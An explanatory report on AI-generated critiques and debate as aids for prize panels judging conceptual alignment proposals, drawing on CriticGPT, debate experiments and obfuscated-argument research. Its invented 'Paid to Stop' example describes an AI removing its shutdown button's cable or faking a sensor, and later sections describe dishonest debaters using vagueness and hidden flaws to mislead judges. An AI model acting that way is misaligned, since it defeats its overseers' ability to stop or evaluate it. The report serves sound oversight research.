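# AI-generated critiques and debate as aids for human judges of conceptual proposals

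## What a panel judging conceptual proposals has to decide

AI-generated critiques and debates are meant to help a person judge somebody else's argument. In a critique, one AI system argues against a piece of work. In a debate, two systems take opposite sides and the person decides between them. Both ideas come from research on how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot easily check, but they may also suit prize panels. Several organisations that work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, have offered prizes for written ideas. They then had a hundred or more entries to read, only a few judges, and no list of correct answers to judge against. None of these prizes appears to have tested AI aids in a controlled trial, so most of the evidence comes from other tasks, such as checking computer code, answering questions about a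 story and reviewing conference papers.

Such a panel reads mostly conceptual proposals, which are submissions whose merit rests on argument, with no experiment, proof or accepted method that settles whether they are right. This definition follows *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025), which calls a question conceptual when nobody has realistic access to the true answer or a widely accepted way of finding it, but people can still make progress by weighing arguments. Free will is a standard example. Whether a given chemical causes cancer is not a conceptual question, even if the answer is hard to find.

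Many real entries combine mathematical proofs with conceptual arguments. Elliott Thornley won $16,000 from AI Alignment Awards, a pair of research contests that announced its winners in July 2023, for an essay on designing AI agents that let people switch them off. A mathematician can check the two theorems he proves, but can't settle whether he is right that one particular assumption behind them is the best one to give up.

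### An invented entry

AI Alignment Awards asked entrants to explain in 500 words how to make sure that powerful AI systems stay open to being shut down. The following entry to a similar contest, *Paid to Stop*, is invented and shorter than most.

> An AI system runs a parcel warehouse and earns one point for each parcel it sorts. The warehouse has a shutdown button. If somebody presses it, the system loses every point it would have earned in the rest of the day, so it has a reason to resist. I propose that whenever somebody presses the button, the designers credit the system with the points it would otherwise have expected to earn. Suppose it expects 100 points from a full day. If nobody presses the button, it gets 100. If somebody presses it at noon, after 40 parcels, the system keeps its 40 points and receives 60 more. The total is the same either way, so the system neither gains nor loses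 from a press. It will therefore leave the button in working order, and its operators can stop it whenever they choose.

The flaw is in the last sentence. A system that loses nothing when the button is pressed still has no reason to keep the button working. Suppose the button's cable runs across the sorting floor, and the system could sort 101 parcels a day if the cable were gone. It scores 100 points with the cable in place, whether or not anyone presses the button, and 101 without it. So it removes the cable, and then nobody can stop it.

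A judge in a hurry could easily miss this flaw, because everything before the last sentence is sound and the arithmetic is correct. Whoever invents an entry knows where its flaw is, but a real panel has to find it. The entry is conceptual because the panel, having found the flaw, would still have to decide whether a small repair rescues the idea and whether a half-right idea deserves funding.

### How Open Philanthropy judged 135 essays

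The best-documented contest of this type is the AI Worldviews Contest (Open Philanthropy, 2023). Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving, ran it to find considerations that might change its own views. Each essay addressed either the probability that somebody develops AGI by January 2043 or the probability that, if AGI arrives by 2070, loss of control over it causes an existential catastrophe. AGI here means roughly AI that can do nearly all economically valuable tasks at human cost or less. The judges' initial estimates ranged from about 10% to about 45% on the AGI question and from about 5% to about 50% on the catastrophe question.

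The contest drew 135 submissions, according to Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (2023). Open Philanthropy's *AI Worldviews Contest Official Rules* (2023) set out three rounds of judging. One or two judges first read each essay blind, only to decide whether it was a good-faith entry. One to four judges then cut the remaining essays to at least 24 finalists, and one to eight judges picked six winners, who shared $225,000. All three rounds had to fit between the 31 May deadline and roughly the end of August. The rules set dates and numbers of judges but no reading time per essay. They also warn that judges may find long essays harder to engage with and may give them fewer points, so the shortage of time could affect the scores.

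In the two later rounds, each judge scored essays from 0 to 10 on how far they uncovered considerations that changed the judge's beliefs (weighted 67%) and how far they clarified the underlying concepts (33%). Neither criterion was explicitly about whether the essay was correct. Schukraft wrote that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries, and sometimes liked an essay because it argued crisply for a conclusion they rejected. AI Alignment Awards likewise gave $11,000 to an entry by Thane Ruthenis although John Wentworth, one of its three final-round judges, called the proposal itself not particularly promising. Wentworth valued the author's grasp of one part of the problem.

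Whether a panel judged correctly depends on what the prize rewards, which could be soundness, usefulness to the judges, or the author's promise. An AI critic that is good at finding errors helps mainly with soundness. After *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023) introduced the contest, a commenter asked for outside experts on the panel because the arguments that persuade Open Philanthropy may differ from those that are actually good. Others replied that an organisation trying to inform its own decisions is the best judge of what informs them. Both sides have a point, but only the commenter's aim gives "flawed entry" a meaning that doesn't depend on who is reading, so this report uses the term in that sense from here on.

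One alignment prize made soundness the test, or nearly did. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) asked for ways to train an AI model to answer straightforward questions honestly when it knows the answer. Under ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, an entry qualified for the basic $5,000 if it handled every counterexample already on ARC's list, so that a critic would need a new one to break it. ARC could also publish new counterexamples during the contest, which later entries had to handle. In effect, entries were judged by critique, with people as the critics. ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes.

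### What each aid puts in front of the judge

Take a judge who has just read *Paid to Stop* and rather likes it.

A critique is a text that argues against an entry by pointing to a specific flaw. A good critic model (an AI system trained or prompted to write critiques) would point out, as in the cable example, that the payment makes the system indifferent to a press, that nothing in the proposal rewards a working button, and that one extra parcel is enough to tip the balance. The judge can check this against the entry in a minute or two. A poor critic model might object that nobody can know how many parcels the system would have sorted after noon. That sounds damaging, but it misreads the entry, which pays out the *expected* number. In both cases the judge checks a claimed flaw instead of searching for one. This is usually quicker, but it makes the judge dependent on which flaws the critic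 raises.

A steelman is the strongest honest case for an entry, written by someone other than its author. For *Paid to Stop*, it might be that one simple rule removes the main motive an AI system has for fighting its operators, and that the rule works even if the system has no idea why they want it to stop. An honest writer would have to drop the claim that the system will look after its button, or fix the proposal so that the claim holds, for example by adding two points a day for a working button. (With those points, which are also included in the compensation after a press, keeping the cable earns 102 points and removing it earns 101.) The fixed version is better than the one the entrant submitted, so the judge has to decide which of the two is competing for the prize.

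In a debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge who decides. The opponent of *Paid to Stop* raises the problem of the cable, and the defender answers with the two-point payment. The opponent replies that the payment must depend on some sensor, and that a system that can fake the sensor's reading collects the two points with the cable gone. The judge sees this reply only in a debate, because a critique alone leaves out the repair and a steelman leaves out what is wrong with it. However, a debate gives the judge more to read, and the better debater may win instead of the better case.

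Researchers who test debate usually compare it with consultancy, in which one AI system argues without an opponent for a side the experimenters assign. In the instructions printed in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), the consultant's goal is to persuade the judge of its assigned statement over three rounds, while the judge asks follow-up questions. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), the judge asks no questions, and the consultant argues for the correct side half of the time.

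A steelman shown alone is much like this second, silent kind of consultancy, because one side argues for one answer and nobody replies. The steelman's writer is supposed to be honest, which a consultant need not be, but the judge cannot tell whether the writer was. And since the writer produces a steelman for every entry, the judge sees a skilled argument for the wrong verdict on each flawed one. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), human consultants arguing for the wrong answer deceived judges 40% of the time. Those judges were answering questions about a story they could not read, whereas a prize judge can look things up in the entry, so 40% is probably too high for a panel, though nobody has measured by how much.

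A critique shown alone is a one-sided case for rejection. Showing the judge the proposal and the critique side by side matches what the self-play experiment calls double consultancy, in which the judge sees two one-sided cases with no rebuttal. The experiment measures what refutation adds by comparing results under double consultancy with results under debate. A panel could likewise ask what refutation adds before spending money and reading time on a full debate for each entry.

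### Throughput and the judgment standard

These aids could help a panel in two ways, by increasing its throughput or by improving its judgment standard. Throughput is the number of entries a panel can assess in a given number of judge-hours. The judgment standard is how reliably the panel accepts sound entries and rejects flawed ones. The same standard applies to every entry.

Throughput is easy to measure by counting the entries judged and the hours spent. Adding critiques won't necessarily increase it, since a judge who reads the entry, the critique and then the entry again may be slower than one who reads the entry alone.

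A panel applying the judgment standard can pass a flawed entry (false acceptance) or turn down a sound one (false rejection). A single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish these errors. If 10 entries in 100 are sound, a panel that rejects everything is right 90 times and makes no false acceptances, but it is useless because it finds none of the sound entries. A critic model that objects to every entry could push a tired panel in that direction while making the judges feel more rigorous. False rejections are also harder to notice, because rejected entries get no further attention. In the discussion under Schukraft and Favaloro's announcement, Schukraft worried that the panel might make this error by failing to recognise an excellent point from someone whose style and habits of reasoning were unfamiliar to it.

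Counting either error requires knowing which entries were sound, and for conceptual proposals nobody knows. Better judges would not solve this, because they disagree too. AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* describes a contest with 90 entries, in which Rudolf Laine won the top prize of $7,000 for arguing that much of wisdom consists of stored results from past problem-solving. Two philosophers on the panel differed over the essay's central distinction. Bradford Saad found that it explained much of how wisdom differs from intelligence, while David Manley argued that what makes a judgment wise has more to do with the other side of the distinction. Neither misread the essay. Schukraft likewise could easily imagine a different panel reasonably choosing different winners for the Worldviews Contest. If so, an aid does not make the judging better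 or worse merely by changing who wins.

The most direct substitute for the missing answer key is to plant flaws. An experimenter deliberately adds an error to an entry that looks sound, as in the last sentence of *Paid to Stop*, and counts how many judges find it with and without the aid. The judges also need to read unaltered entries, because otherwise a panel that objects to everything would score perfectly. This method only tests for flaws that someone already knows how to make, and the errors that matter most in alignment may be ones that no experimenter would think of planting.

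Another substitute is to check whether the quick, aided verdict matches the one that careful people reach when they have much more time. Cooper and colleagues made a similar comparison using critiques of philosophical and AI-safety arguments. Their raters scored 52 critiques separately, then discussed the scores for seven to eight hours over two meetings, and further in writing. Before the discussion, each rater's scores lay on average between 0.081 and 0.127 from the group's final average, by a weighted distance between ratings on scales from 0 to 1. Afterwards the range was 0.058 to 0.069. The raters had instructions to change their scores only for reasons and never merely because others disagreed, which reduces the risk of conformity. Still, people who talk for eight hours tend to converge whether or not they are right, and deliberation won't correct a blind spot they all share. The raters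 were also judging critiques, which were often short, and a panel would need far longer to deliberate over each whole proposal.

The easiest substitute is stability, which means checking whether the verdict holds when the same judges score the entry again after an interval, or when a second panel scores it. Even a careful rater's scores can change. Cooper's own first scores in that exercise lay 0.123 from the eventual group average, and when she rechecked most of them, before any discussion, the distance fell to 0.077. A verdict that changes on a second reading cannot have been reliable both times, but a verdict that holds may still be unreliable. If both panels read the same AI critique before they score, they may agree because it pulled them the same way, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Two panels given the mistaken objection about parcels sorted after noon could both turn down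 *Paid to Stop* without either having noticed the cable.

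## AI critics for summaries and computer code

OpenAI published studies in 2022 and 2024 on whether critiques from a model help people find flaws in someone else's work. The models are now old, but both studies have the advantage of planted flaws. A 2026 experiment replaced the human judge with an AI to test when a critic helps.

### Critiques of summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) worked with short summaries that answer a question about a text. In one example, the summary gives a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique points out that the kingdom is in a video game. The researchers trained a language model on human-written critiques to write its own.

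In the main experiment, paid evaluators listed as many flaws as they could in a summary. Each text had three summaries: one by the model, one that a person wrote honestly, and one in which the same person deliberately hid a flaw. For each summary, one evaluator worked without help, while another saw eight critiques from the model, ranked by the model's own estimate of their helpfulness, and could adopt any of them with a click. Six different people evaluated the summaries of each text.

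The evaluators who saw critiques listed about 50% more flaws. On the model's own summaries, they found at least one flaw 78% of the time, compared with 54% without help, and the average rating they gave fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Evaluators might also list more flaws if they simply believed every critique, so the planted flaws are a better test. Evaluators found those 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without.

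The people who had planted the flaws also judged whether each objection to their summaries was valid. They accepted 71% of the objections from assisted evaluators and 73% from unassisted ones, so the critiques did not make the average objection noticeably worse. But assisted evaluators raised more objections, so the number of mistaken ones rose from roughly 0.2 to 0.4 per summary. The experiment included no summaries known to be flawless, so it can't measure how often a critique leads someone to mark down sound work.

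It also found that evaluators took about as long with the critiques as without them. There was little time to save, since a person needs only about ten minutes to evaluate one of these summaries, according to OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022). A panel that got the same result would catch more flaws per entry but would not review more entries in the same time.

A model can also classify a summary as flawed without being able to state the flaw. Saunders and colleagues trained the same model to give a yes-or-no verdict on whether a summary has a flaw and to write a critique. They then took pairs of summaries and picked the better one, either by the model's yes-or-no score or by how severe people found the flaws in its critiques. Choosing by score gave better summaries than choosing by critique, and the gap was no smaller in larger models. Among simpler test problems,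 a logic task showed the same gap, but six-digit addition and reading-comprehension questions showed the reverse. Some of the gap may come from irrelevant clues, such as a careless writer's style, which the model could have recognised without finding any particular error.

A critic's failure to name a serious flaw is therefore only weak evidence to a panel that an entry is sound. Giving the judges the yes-or-no score as well wouldn't help much, because they can't check a number without a reason.

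### Planted bugs and invented bugs

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) moved from summaries to computer code, training CriticGPT, a model of the GPT-4 family, to criticise short programs by ChatGPT. Most of the training material came from programs into which contractors had inserted subtle bugs. For each bug, the contractor wrote the comment a reviewer would have made on catching it. To keep the bugs hard to find, contractors were supposed to check that an existing AI critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked their own comment alongside three AI critiques of the altered program. A scoring model learned to predict these rankings, and CriticGPT learned by trial and error to write critiques that got high scores.

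Planting bugs mattered because people are bad at ranking critiques without a known flaw to check them against. The contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques of real ChatGPT code was better, and agreed much more when they had a description of the bug. Critics trained without planted bugs did far worse. But the simplest version of CriticGPT learned to leave out kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs, and a critic trained on planted flaws in alignment proposals might have similar gaps.

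CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than human contractors. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and spent around 50 minutes on each program. On code where the bugs were ChatGPT's own, raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to a contractor's 63% of the time.

CriticGPT also invented bugs. An invented flaw is a problem that a critique describes but the work does not have, like the mistaken objection to *Paid to Stop* about parcels sorted after noon. A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this trade-off. Their search procedure produced 28 candidate critiques of each program and kept the one with the highest value of

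score from the scoring model + *w* × number of passages criticised.

A larger *w* favours longer critiques, which miss fewer bugs but invent more. McAleese and colleagues did not know which value of *w* was best. An invented flaw takes a panel time to check and may lose a sound entry the prize. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), a study of AI systems that audit code, reports a false-positive rate beside every detection rate, and a panel choosing a critic should ask for both figures.

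People can filter out some of the invented bugs. In one condition, contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and could keep, delete or edit them, or add their own. They mostly kept or deleted comments. The resulting critiques were more comprehensive than those of contractors working alone, and about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's. They contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's critiques but more than those of contractors working alone, so the contractors missed some invented bugs even though they could have run the code. Raters preferred the team's critique to a lone contractor's 60% of the time, no more often than they preferred critiques CriticGPT wrote alone.

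McAleese and colleagues also tested CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that one person had rated flawless, most of which did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person read the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who saw no critique gave "flawless" answers similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. Part of the difference is due to selection, since the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT criticized. Some second raters may also have been persuaded by a mistaken objection.

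McAleese and colleagues' least favorable result for AI critics, reported in an appendix, comes from the experiment that most resembles a prize panel. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard programming problem was correct. They saw a critique of each solution but could not run the code. The critiques made no significant difference. The researchers suspect the test put the critic at a disadvantage, because they had sampled ChatGPT many times to find solutions this hard to tell apart but gave an early version of the critic only one attempt at each. A critic with more computing time might have done better. Still, this was their only experiment that measured whether people reached the right verdict, as a panel must.

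### A proposer, a critic and a weaker judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, measured verdicts directly, with AI models in every role. A proposer writes a solution to a problem. A critic, usually the same model, says whether it agrees that the solution is correct and why. Both then argue for two rounds, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. This judge sees the whole problem and the whole solution, as a prize judge would. The problems were 976 programming-contest tasks and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from examples of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid.

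The comparison condition was a mild form of consultancy, in which the proposer defended its own solution instead of an assigned side. This made consultancy a stronger baseline than it is in most experiments.

Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1. For the verdict "correct", let *P* be the share of the judge's "correct" verdicts that are right, and *R* the share of correct solutions that the judge accepts. Then

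F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the verdicts "correct" and "incorrect", so a judge who always gives the same answer scores poorly. If 75 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge who accepts them all is right 75% of the time but has a macro-F1 of only 0.43.

Debate raised macro-F1 for three of the five pairings of debaters and judge. The table shows the gain in hundredths of macro-F1, and false acceptances as a percentage of all solutions judged. The last column shows the percentage of the judge's correct verdicts that were based on some checking of its own, such as working through the program on an example. The last two columns list consultancy first, then debate.

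| Debaters / judge | Task | Gain from debate | False acceptances | Judge did its own checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 16.0 → 8.7 | 99 → 98 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 18.3 → 8.3 | 88 → 91 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 27.7 → 18.5 | 100 → 100 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | 13.5 → 13.5 | 82 → 31 |
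| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 13.3 → 14.9 | 67 → 53 |

Where debate helped, it mainly stopped judges from accepting wrong solutions. False rejections were already rare under consultancy on these three pairings (at most 3.5% of all solutions) and did not increase with debate. The gain on the larger Qwen pairing depends partly on the judge's instructions and falls to 7.3 with simpler ones.

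The puzzle results are also relevant to steelmen, which resemble this kind of consultancy. Showing the Opus judge the proposer's defence, rather than the bare solution, cut its false rejections from 21.0% to 2.5% of all solutions but raised its false acceptances from 16.0% to 27.7%. The Gemini judge's error rates changed in the same directions. A panel that reads only steelmen should expect to accept some sound entries it would otherwise have rejected, but also to accept more flawed ones.

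The rebuttals did not measurably improve the judge's verdicts. When the judge saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement, its macro-F1 was statistically indistinguishable from its score after a full debate on all three pairings that benefited, and 94% to 99% of the verdicts were the same. On the larger Qwen pairing, the single critique used about half as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as the full debate and cost 2.1 cents per problem instead of 5.9. A second proposer was not an effective substitute for the critic. Elasky and colleagues tried one on two code pairings, and it made no detectable difference on the first and lowered macro-F1 on the other.

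A panel short of reading time should therefore start with one critique per entry rather than a debate. But Elasky and colleagues asked only whether a solution was correct as it stood, so a defender could not earn credit by repairing it in a rebuttal. A panel deciding whether to fund a half-right idea might learn more from the defender's answer. The critic in the study was also free to agree with the proposer, and its agreement gave the judge information that a critic told to attack every entry would not provide.

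### When the critic helped

Elasky and colleagues explain the split between the pairings with two conditions that must both hold. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge has to check the critic's claim instead of repeating it.

On the three pairings where the critic helped the judge, the critic had a higher macro-F1 than a judge who saw only the solution. On the other two, their scores were about equal, so the judge had nothing to gain from the critic. Models were better at checking solutions than at producing them on all five pairings, so that advantage alone was not enough to make a critic helpful.

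In one programming task, the program had to answer "No" when no tree (a branching diagram) could have the requested total. The smallest possible total for three nodes is 5, but the program rejected only totals below 3. Without a critic, the judge in the larger Qwen pairing tested the problem's examples and one trivial case, then accepted the program. When a critic pointed to the minimum, the judge tested a total of 3 itself and found that the program failed.

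The gpt-oss judge did the opposite on another task, where the critic correctly said that the program gave the wrong output for an input of 0. The judge responded with a table in which the program treats 0 as a special case, which the code does not do, and accepted the program with a stated confidence of 0.99. As the table above shows, both judges in the pairings that did not benefit checked less when a critic was present.

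With only five pairings, this explanation is a hypothesis, as Elasky and colleagues say. Each pairing met both conditions or neither, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two conditions, and it can't cleanly separate either from the effect of general ability. In the three pairings that benefited, judges who saw the critic scored within three points of the critic's own macro-F1. Copying the critic's verdicts would have produced similar scores, so the evidence that the judges were checking rather than copying rests on an AI model's classifications of their behaviour, which no person checked.

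A better judge gains less from a critic. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the smaller Qwen judge with the model that played the debaters, macro-F1 hardly changed under debate but rose from 0.69 to 0.81 under consultancy, so debate's advantage over consultancy shrank from 14.0 to 3.3 percentage points. If human judges follow the same pattern, expert panels will gain less from a critic than novices would. A panel can test this by giving the critic and a few unaided judges the same set of entries, some with planted flaws, and comparing their errors. Elasky and colleagues recommend a test of this kind before relying on debate.

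### Running a program and judging an argument

One of the sample critiques that McAleese and colleagues print is CriticGPT's review of a program that is supposed to open files only from a folder called "/safedir". The program checks whether the file's path begins with those characters, so according to the critique, a folder with a similar name would pass. Anyone can test this by creating "/safedir2" and running the program. The critique also lists as a flaw that the program opens files only for reading, though somebody might want to write to them. No test can settle whether that is a flaw, because it depends on what the program is for.

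Most objections to a conceptual proposal are more like the complaint about writing to files. Some can be traced, such as the cable objection to *Paid to Stop*, which uses only the entry's own rules. In Elasky and colleagues' experiment, the AI judges traced the code without running it, and that was enough. But somebody who is only reading is easier to fool. Critics objected to correct solutions in 3.0% to 10.7% of the programming tasks and in at most 1.7% of the puzzles. Elasky and colleagues say this is because an invented account of what a program does can look convincing to a reader who doesn't run it, whereas an invented rule for a puzzle has to fit several printed examples. In one case a critic left a step out of its account of a correct program, and repeated the account after the proposer had pointed out the omission. An argument has no printed examples to expose an invented flaw, and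 its steps are less definite than a program's.

Even with code, deciding which answers are correct sometimes takes judgment. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 changes to a widely used software package. All the changes had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, but most had failed stricter ones. Although the models could run the code, they accepted at least 45% of the wrong changes at every effort setting. Shen and Zhang work for a company whose software uses AI reviewers in this way. When the researchers rechecked the answer key, they changed 11 of the 90 labels. They ultimately counted 55 changes as wrong, but for 32 of those it remained unclear whether the original request had required what the failed test checked.

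Elasky and colleagues had the same difficulty with a popular set of 1,140 programming tasks, where an AI evaluator flagged quality problems in 646. One task asked for a list of dates that included both end dates. For 1 to 10 January that is ten dates, but a program had to list nine to pass the test. In their earlier debates on these tasks, judges accepted 90% of the programs that failed the tests, compared with 30% when they saw only the solution. They attribute this mainly to the tests and the unclear instructions. A prize with vague criteria could have the same problem, since the critic and defender could each be correct under a different reading of the rules.

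Scientists who judge whole papers have also noticed the difference between code and argument. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI and human reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. One wrote that the AI reviews were better than the human ones only at checking the code, though another thought an AI review was the best one on the paper. Separate evidence, from people who rate critiques of arguments, is needed to show whether experts can agree on how good those critiques are.

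Elasky and colleagues chose code and puzzles because they could check the verdicts by program, and they say they have not shown the same effect on tasks without such a check. They expect a critic to be most useful when it offers something the judge can test. A panel could ask its critic for the nearest equivalent of a failing input, which is a concrete case, within the entry's own assumptions, where the proposal gives the wrong result. The cable is one such case. The objection about a faked sensor is harder to classify, because the panel must first decide whether the entrant was entitled to assume a working sensor.

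## Debate as an oversight method, and its tests with hidden texts

Unlike a critique, which ends with its objection, a debate is meant to continue until the judge can settle whatever is still in dispute. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* as a way to train AI systems whose answers people can't check directly.

### How a dispute narrows

In a debate, two AI systems see the same question and each gives an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and then a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. That system wins, and training makes both better at winning. After training, a system can answer questions without a debate. A prize panel would instead read the debates themselves, which would be about an entry that neither debater wrote.

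The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, honesty is the best strategy, since a good opponent would expose any dishonesty. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the claim holds for a given kind of question and judge.

"AI safety via debate" illustrates the game with a choice of holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge might have felt sure after any of these statements and been wrong, so the debate should end only when a debater has no useful reply left. The debaters follow a single line of argument instead of listing everything relevant to the choice, and if both play well, each reply is the best one available.

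This narrowing is most exact in arithmetic. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 prime numbers up to 100, when there are 25. Bob asks her to split the total, and she says there are 15 up to 50 and 11 from 51 to 100. The first figure is right, so Bob challenges the second. Alice has to split that range in the same way, and again one of her two figures must be too high. After six splits, she is left claiming that 91 is prime. The judge, who has only added small numbers so far, works out that 91 is 7 × 13, and Alice loses.

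Irving and colleagues describe the general case with a formula. Let *H* be the judge, *q* the question, *x* an answer and *y* an objection. A judge who sees only answers can find a good one if

∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*) = 1,

which means that some answer exists that the judge would accept. With a critic, the condition becomes

∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1,

so the answer must survive every possible objection. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow with the size of the question, perfect debaters can lead a judge who is capable only of quick computations to the right answer on any problem in PSPACE. This is the very large class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy, because real debaters are not perfect and people are not algorithms.

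The prime example works because a false total must contain a false part, Bob can tell which part is false, and the judge can check the last claim herself. Any of these three conditions can fail in arguments about ideas.

### Three moves on *Paid to Stop*

The debate about the warehouse system also narrows with each move.

| Move | What is left in dispute | Can the judge check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent: without the button's cable, the system scores 101 points instead of 100 | Whether anything in the entry rewards a working button | Yes, by rereading the entry |
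| Defender: pay two points a day for a working button | Whether the repair removes the motive, and whether it counts as part of the entry | The arithmetic, yes; the status of the repair depends on the contest's rules |
| Opponent: the system could fake the sensor that reports a working button | Whether the entrant may assume a sensor that the system can't fake | No |

The last point is narrower than the debate's original question but no easier to settle. If the defender replies that engineers can protect a sensor, the dispute becomes one about a forecast for a machine nobody has built, which the judge can't check the way they could check a calculation like 7 × 13.

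Irving and colleagues foresaw some of this difficulty. People often reason with concepts they can't define precisely, which are hard to debate. Many conclusions also rest on several pieces of evidence, while a debate follows only one. Under their rules, a debater can win by refuting one of several points. This is fair if the conclusion depends on every point, but not if each was meant to add a little support. They suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated that confidence. They also worry about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion.

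A panel can avoid part of the problem by choosing a narrower question. If it asks whether the conclusion of *Paid to Stop* follows from the entry as written, the debate can end on a question about the cable, which the judge can check. A debate about whether the entry deserves money will end on a question about the sensor or something even harder to check.

Debate can also make the opponent commit to a particular flaw. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in which Alice has to say where the *first* mistake is. In doing so, she accepts everything before it, and she can't move to a new complaint each time Bob answers the old one. An opponent of *Paid to Stop* would name its last sentence as the first mistake, and so concede the payment rule and the sums.

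The one experiment in the 2018 paper gives some evidence that commitment matters. An AI judge had to identify handwritten digits from six pixels, and got 59.4% right when the pixels were random. Then an honest and a lying debater, both simple search programs, took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The honest one won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to name a false digit in advance, but only 74.4% if any mistake by the judge counted as a win for the liar. Unlike debaters who use words, who can lie about nearly everything, these debaters could not lie about the pixels they revealed.

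### Flaws that nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on trials in which people played the debate game, mostly on physics problems that the judges found hard. At first, dishonest debaters did well by being vague and later choosing whichever meaning suited them. The researchers countered this with cross-examination, which let a debater question a saved copy of the opponent that did not know how the debate had gone since. When the debaters were people, a teammate who had seen only the early part answered instead. The researchers also had to screen judges for attention and critical reasoning, because many of the online workers they first recruited judged poorly.

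They found no remedy for what they call obfuscated arguments. These are long arguments for a false conclusion that contain only a few mistakes, placed so that neither debater can find them. The honest debater knows the conclusion is wrong but can't identify the faulty step.

In the prime-counting example, Bob won because he always knew which half was wrong. Now suppose the debate is about whether some enormous number is prime. Bob knows from a reliable test that it isn't, so it must have a factor no larger than its square root. Alice says it is prime, and splits her claim into two claims, that there are no factors in the lower half of that range and that there are none in the upper half. At least one of these claims is false, but Bob doesn't know which, because his test doesn't reveal any factors and finding one could take longer than the age of the universe. If he guesses which half to challenge,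 Alice splits that half again.

Barnes and Christiano think a judge could probably see through this particular trick. Their recipe for building such arguments works much more widely. To defend a false claim *F*, Alice picks a statement *A* that nobody can settle and that seems as likely to be true as false. She then asserts two things:

1. *A*
2. If *A*, then *F*

If *A* is false, the first assertion is false. If *A* is true, the second is false, because *F* is false. So exactly one assertion is false, but nobody knows which. Alice can defend each assertion the same way, using a new unsettled statement. This gives four claims, then eight, and still only one is false. After five rounds there are 32 claims, and a judge who checks one at random has about a 3% chance of picking the false one.

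An alignment proposal might do this by accident. Suppose it argues that a training method removes every goal that extends more than a day ahead, and that a system without such goals never resists shutdown. A reviewer may be confident that systems trained this way would still resist shutdown, but not know which premise is false.

Honest arguments can be just as long. One of Barnes and Christiano's honest arguments about floating icebergs already had more than 20 claims when only one branch had reached a point the judge could settle. Judges often had to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater on such final points. A reader of the post suggested that the honest debater could argue instead that the opponent's argument is obfuscated. The reply was that an expert may sense this from having solved many similar problems but still be unable to justify it step by step to a layperson.

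Barnes and Christiano conclude that judges can rely on debate to check an argument only if the argument is short enough for the debaters to find any flaw, or robust enough to survive a few flaws. *Paid to Stop* is short enough. A fifty-page essay about the future of AI may not be, which makes a critic's failure to point out a flaw even weaker evidence that the entry is sound. A short entry can raise the same problem if its defender responds to criticism with a long argument.

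Another reader doubted that hidden mistakes are the main obstacle. He argued that people with different worldviews hold sets of beliefs that support one another, so they reject each other's premises and never compare the steps in their arguments. Two judges who disagree about how AI will develop may have this problem, and a debater who finds a flaw in a step won't help them.

### Putting a probability on each step

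Theorists have since looked for rules under which the honest debater doesn't need to find the flaw. The 2018 result allowed honest debaters unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, gives protocols in which the honest side needs only a feasible amount, even against an opponent with vastly more. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by the same researchers, addresses obfuscated arguments directly.

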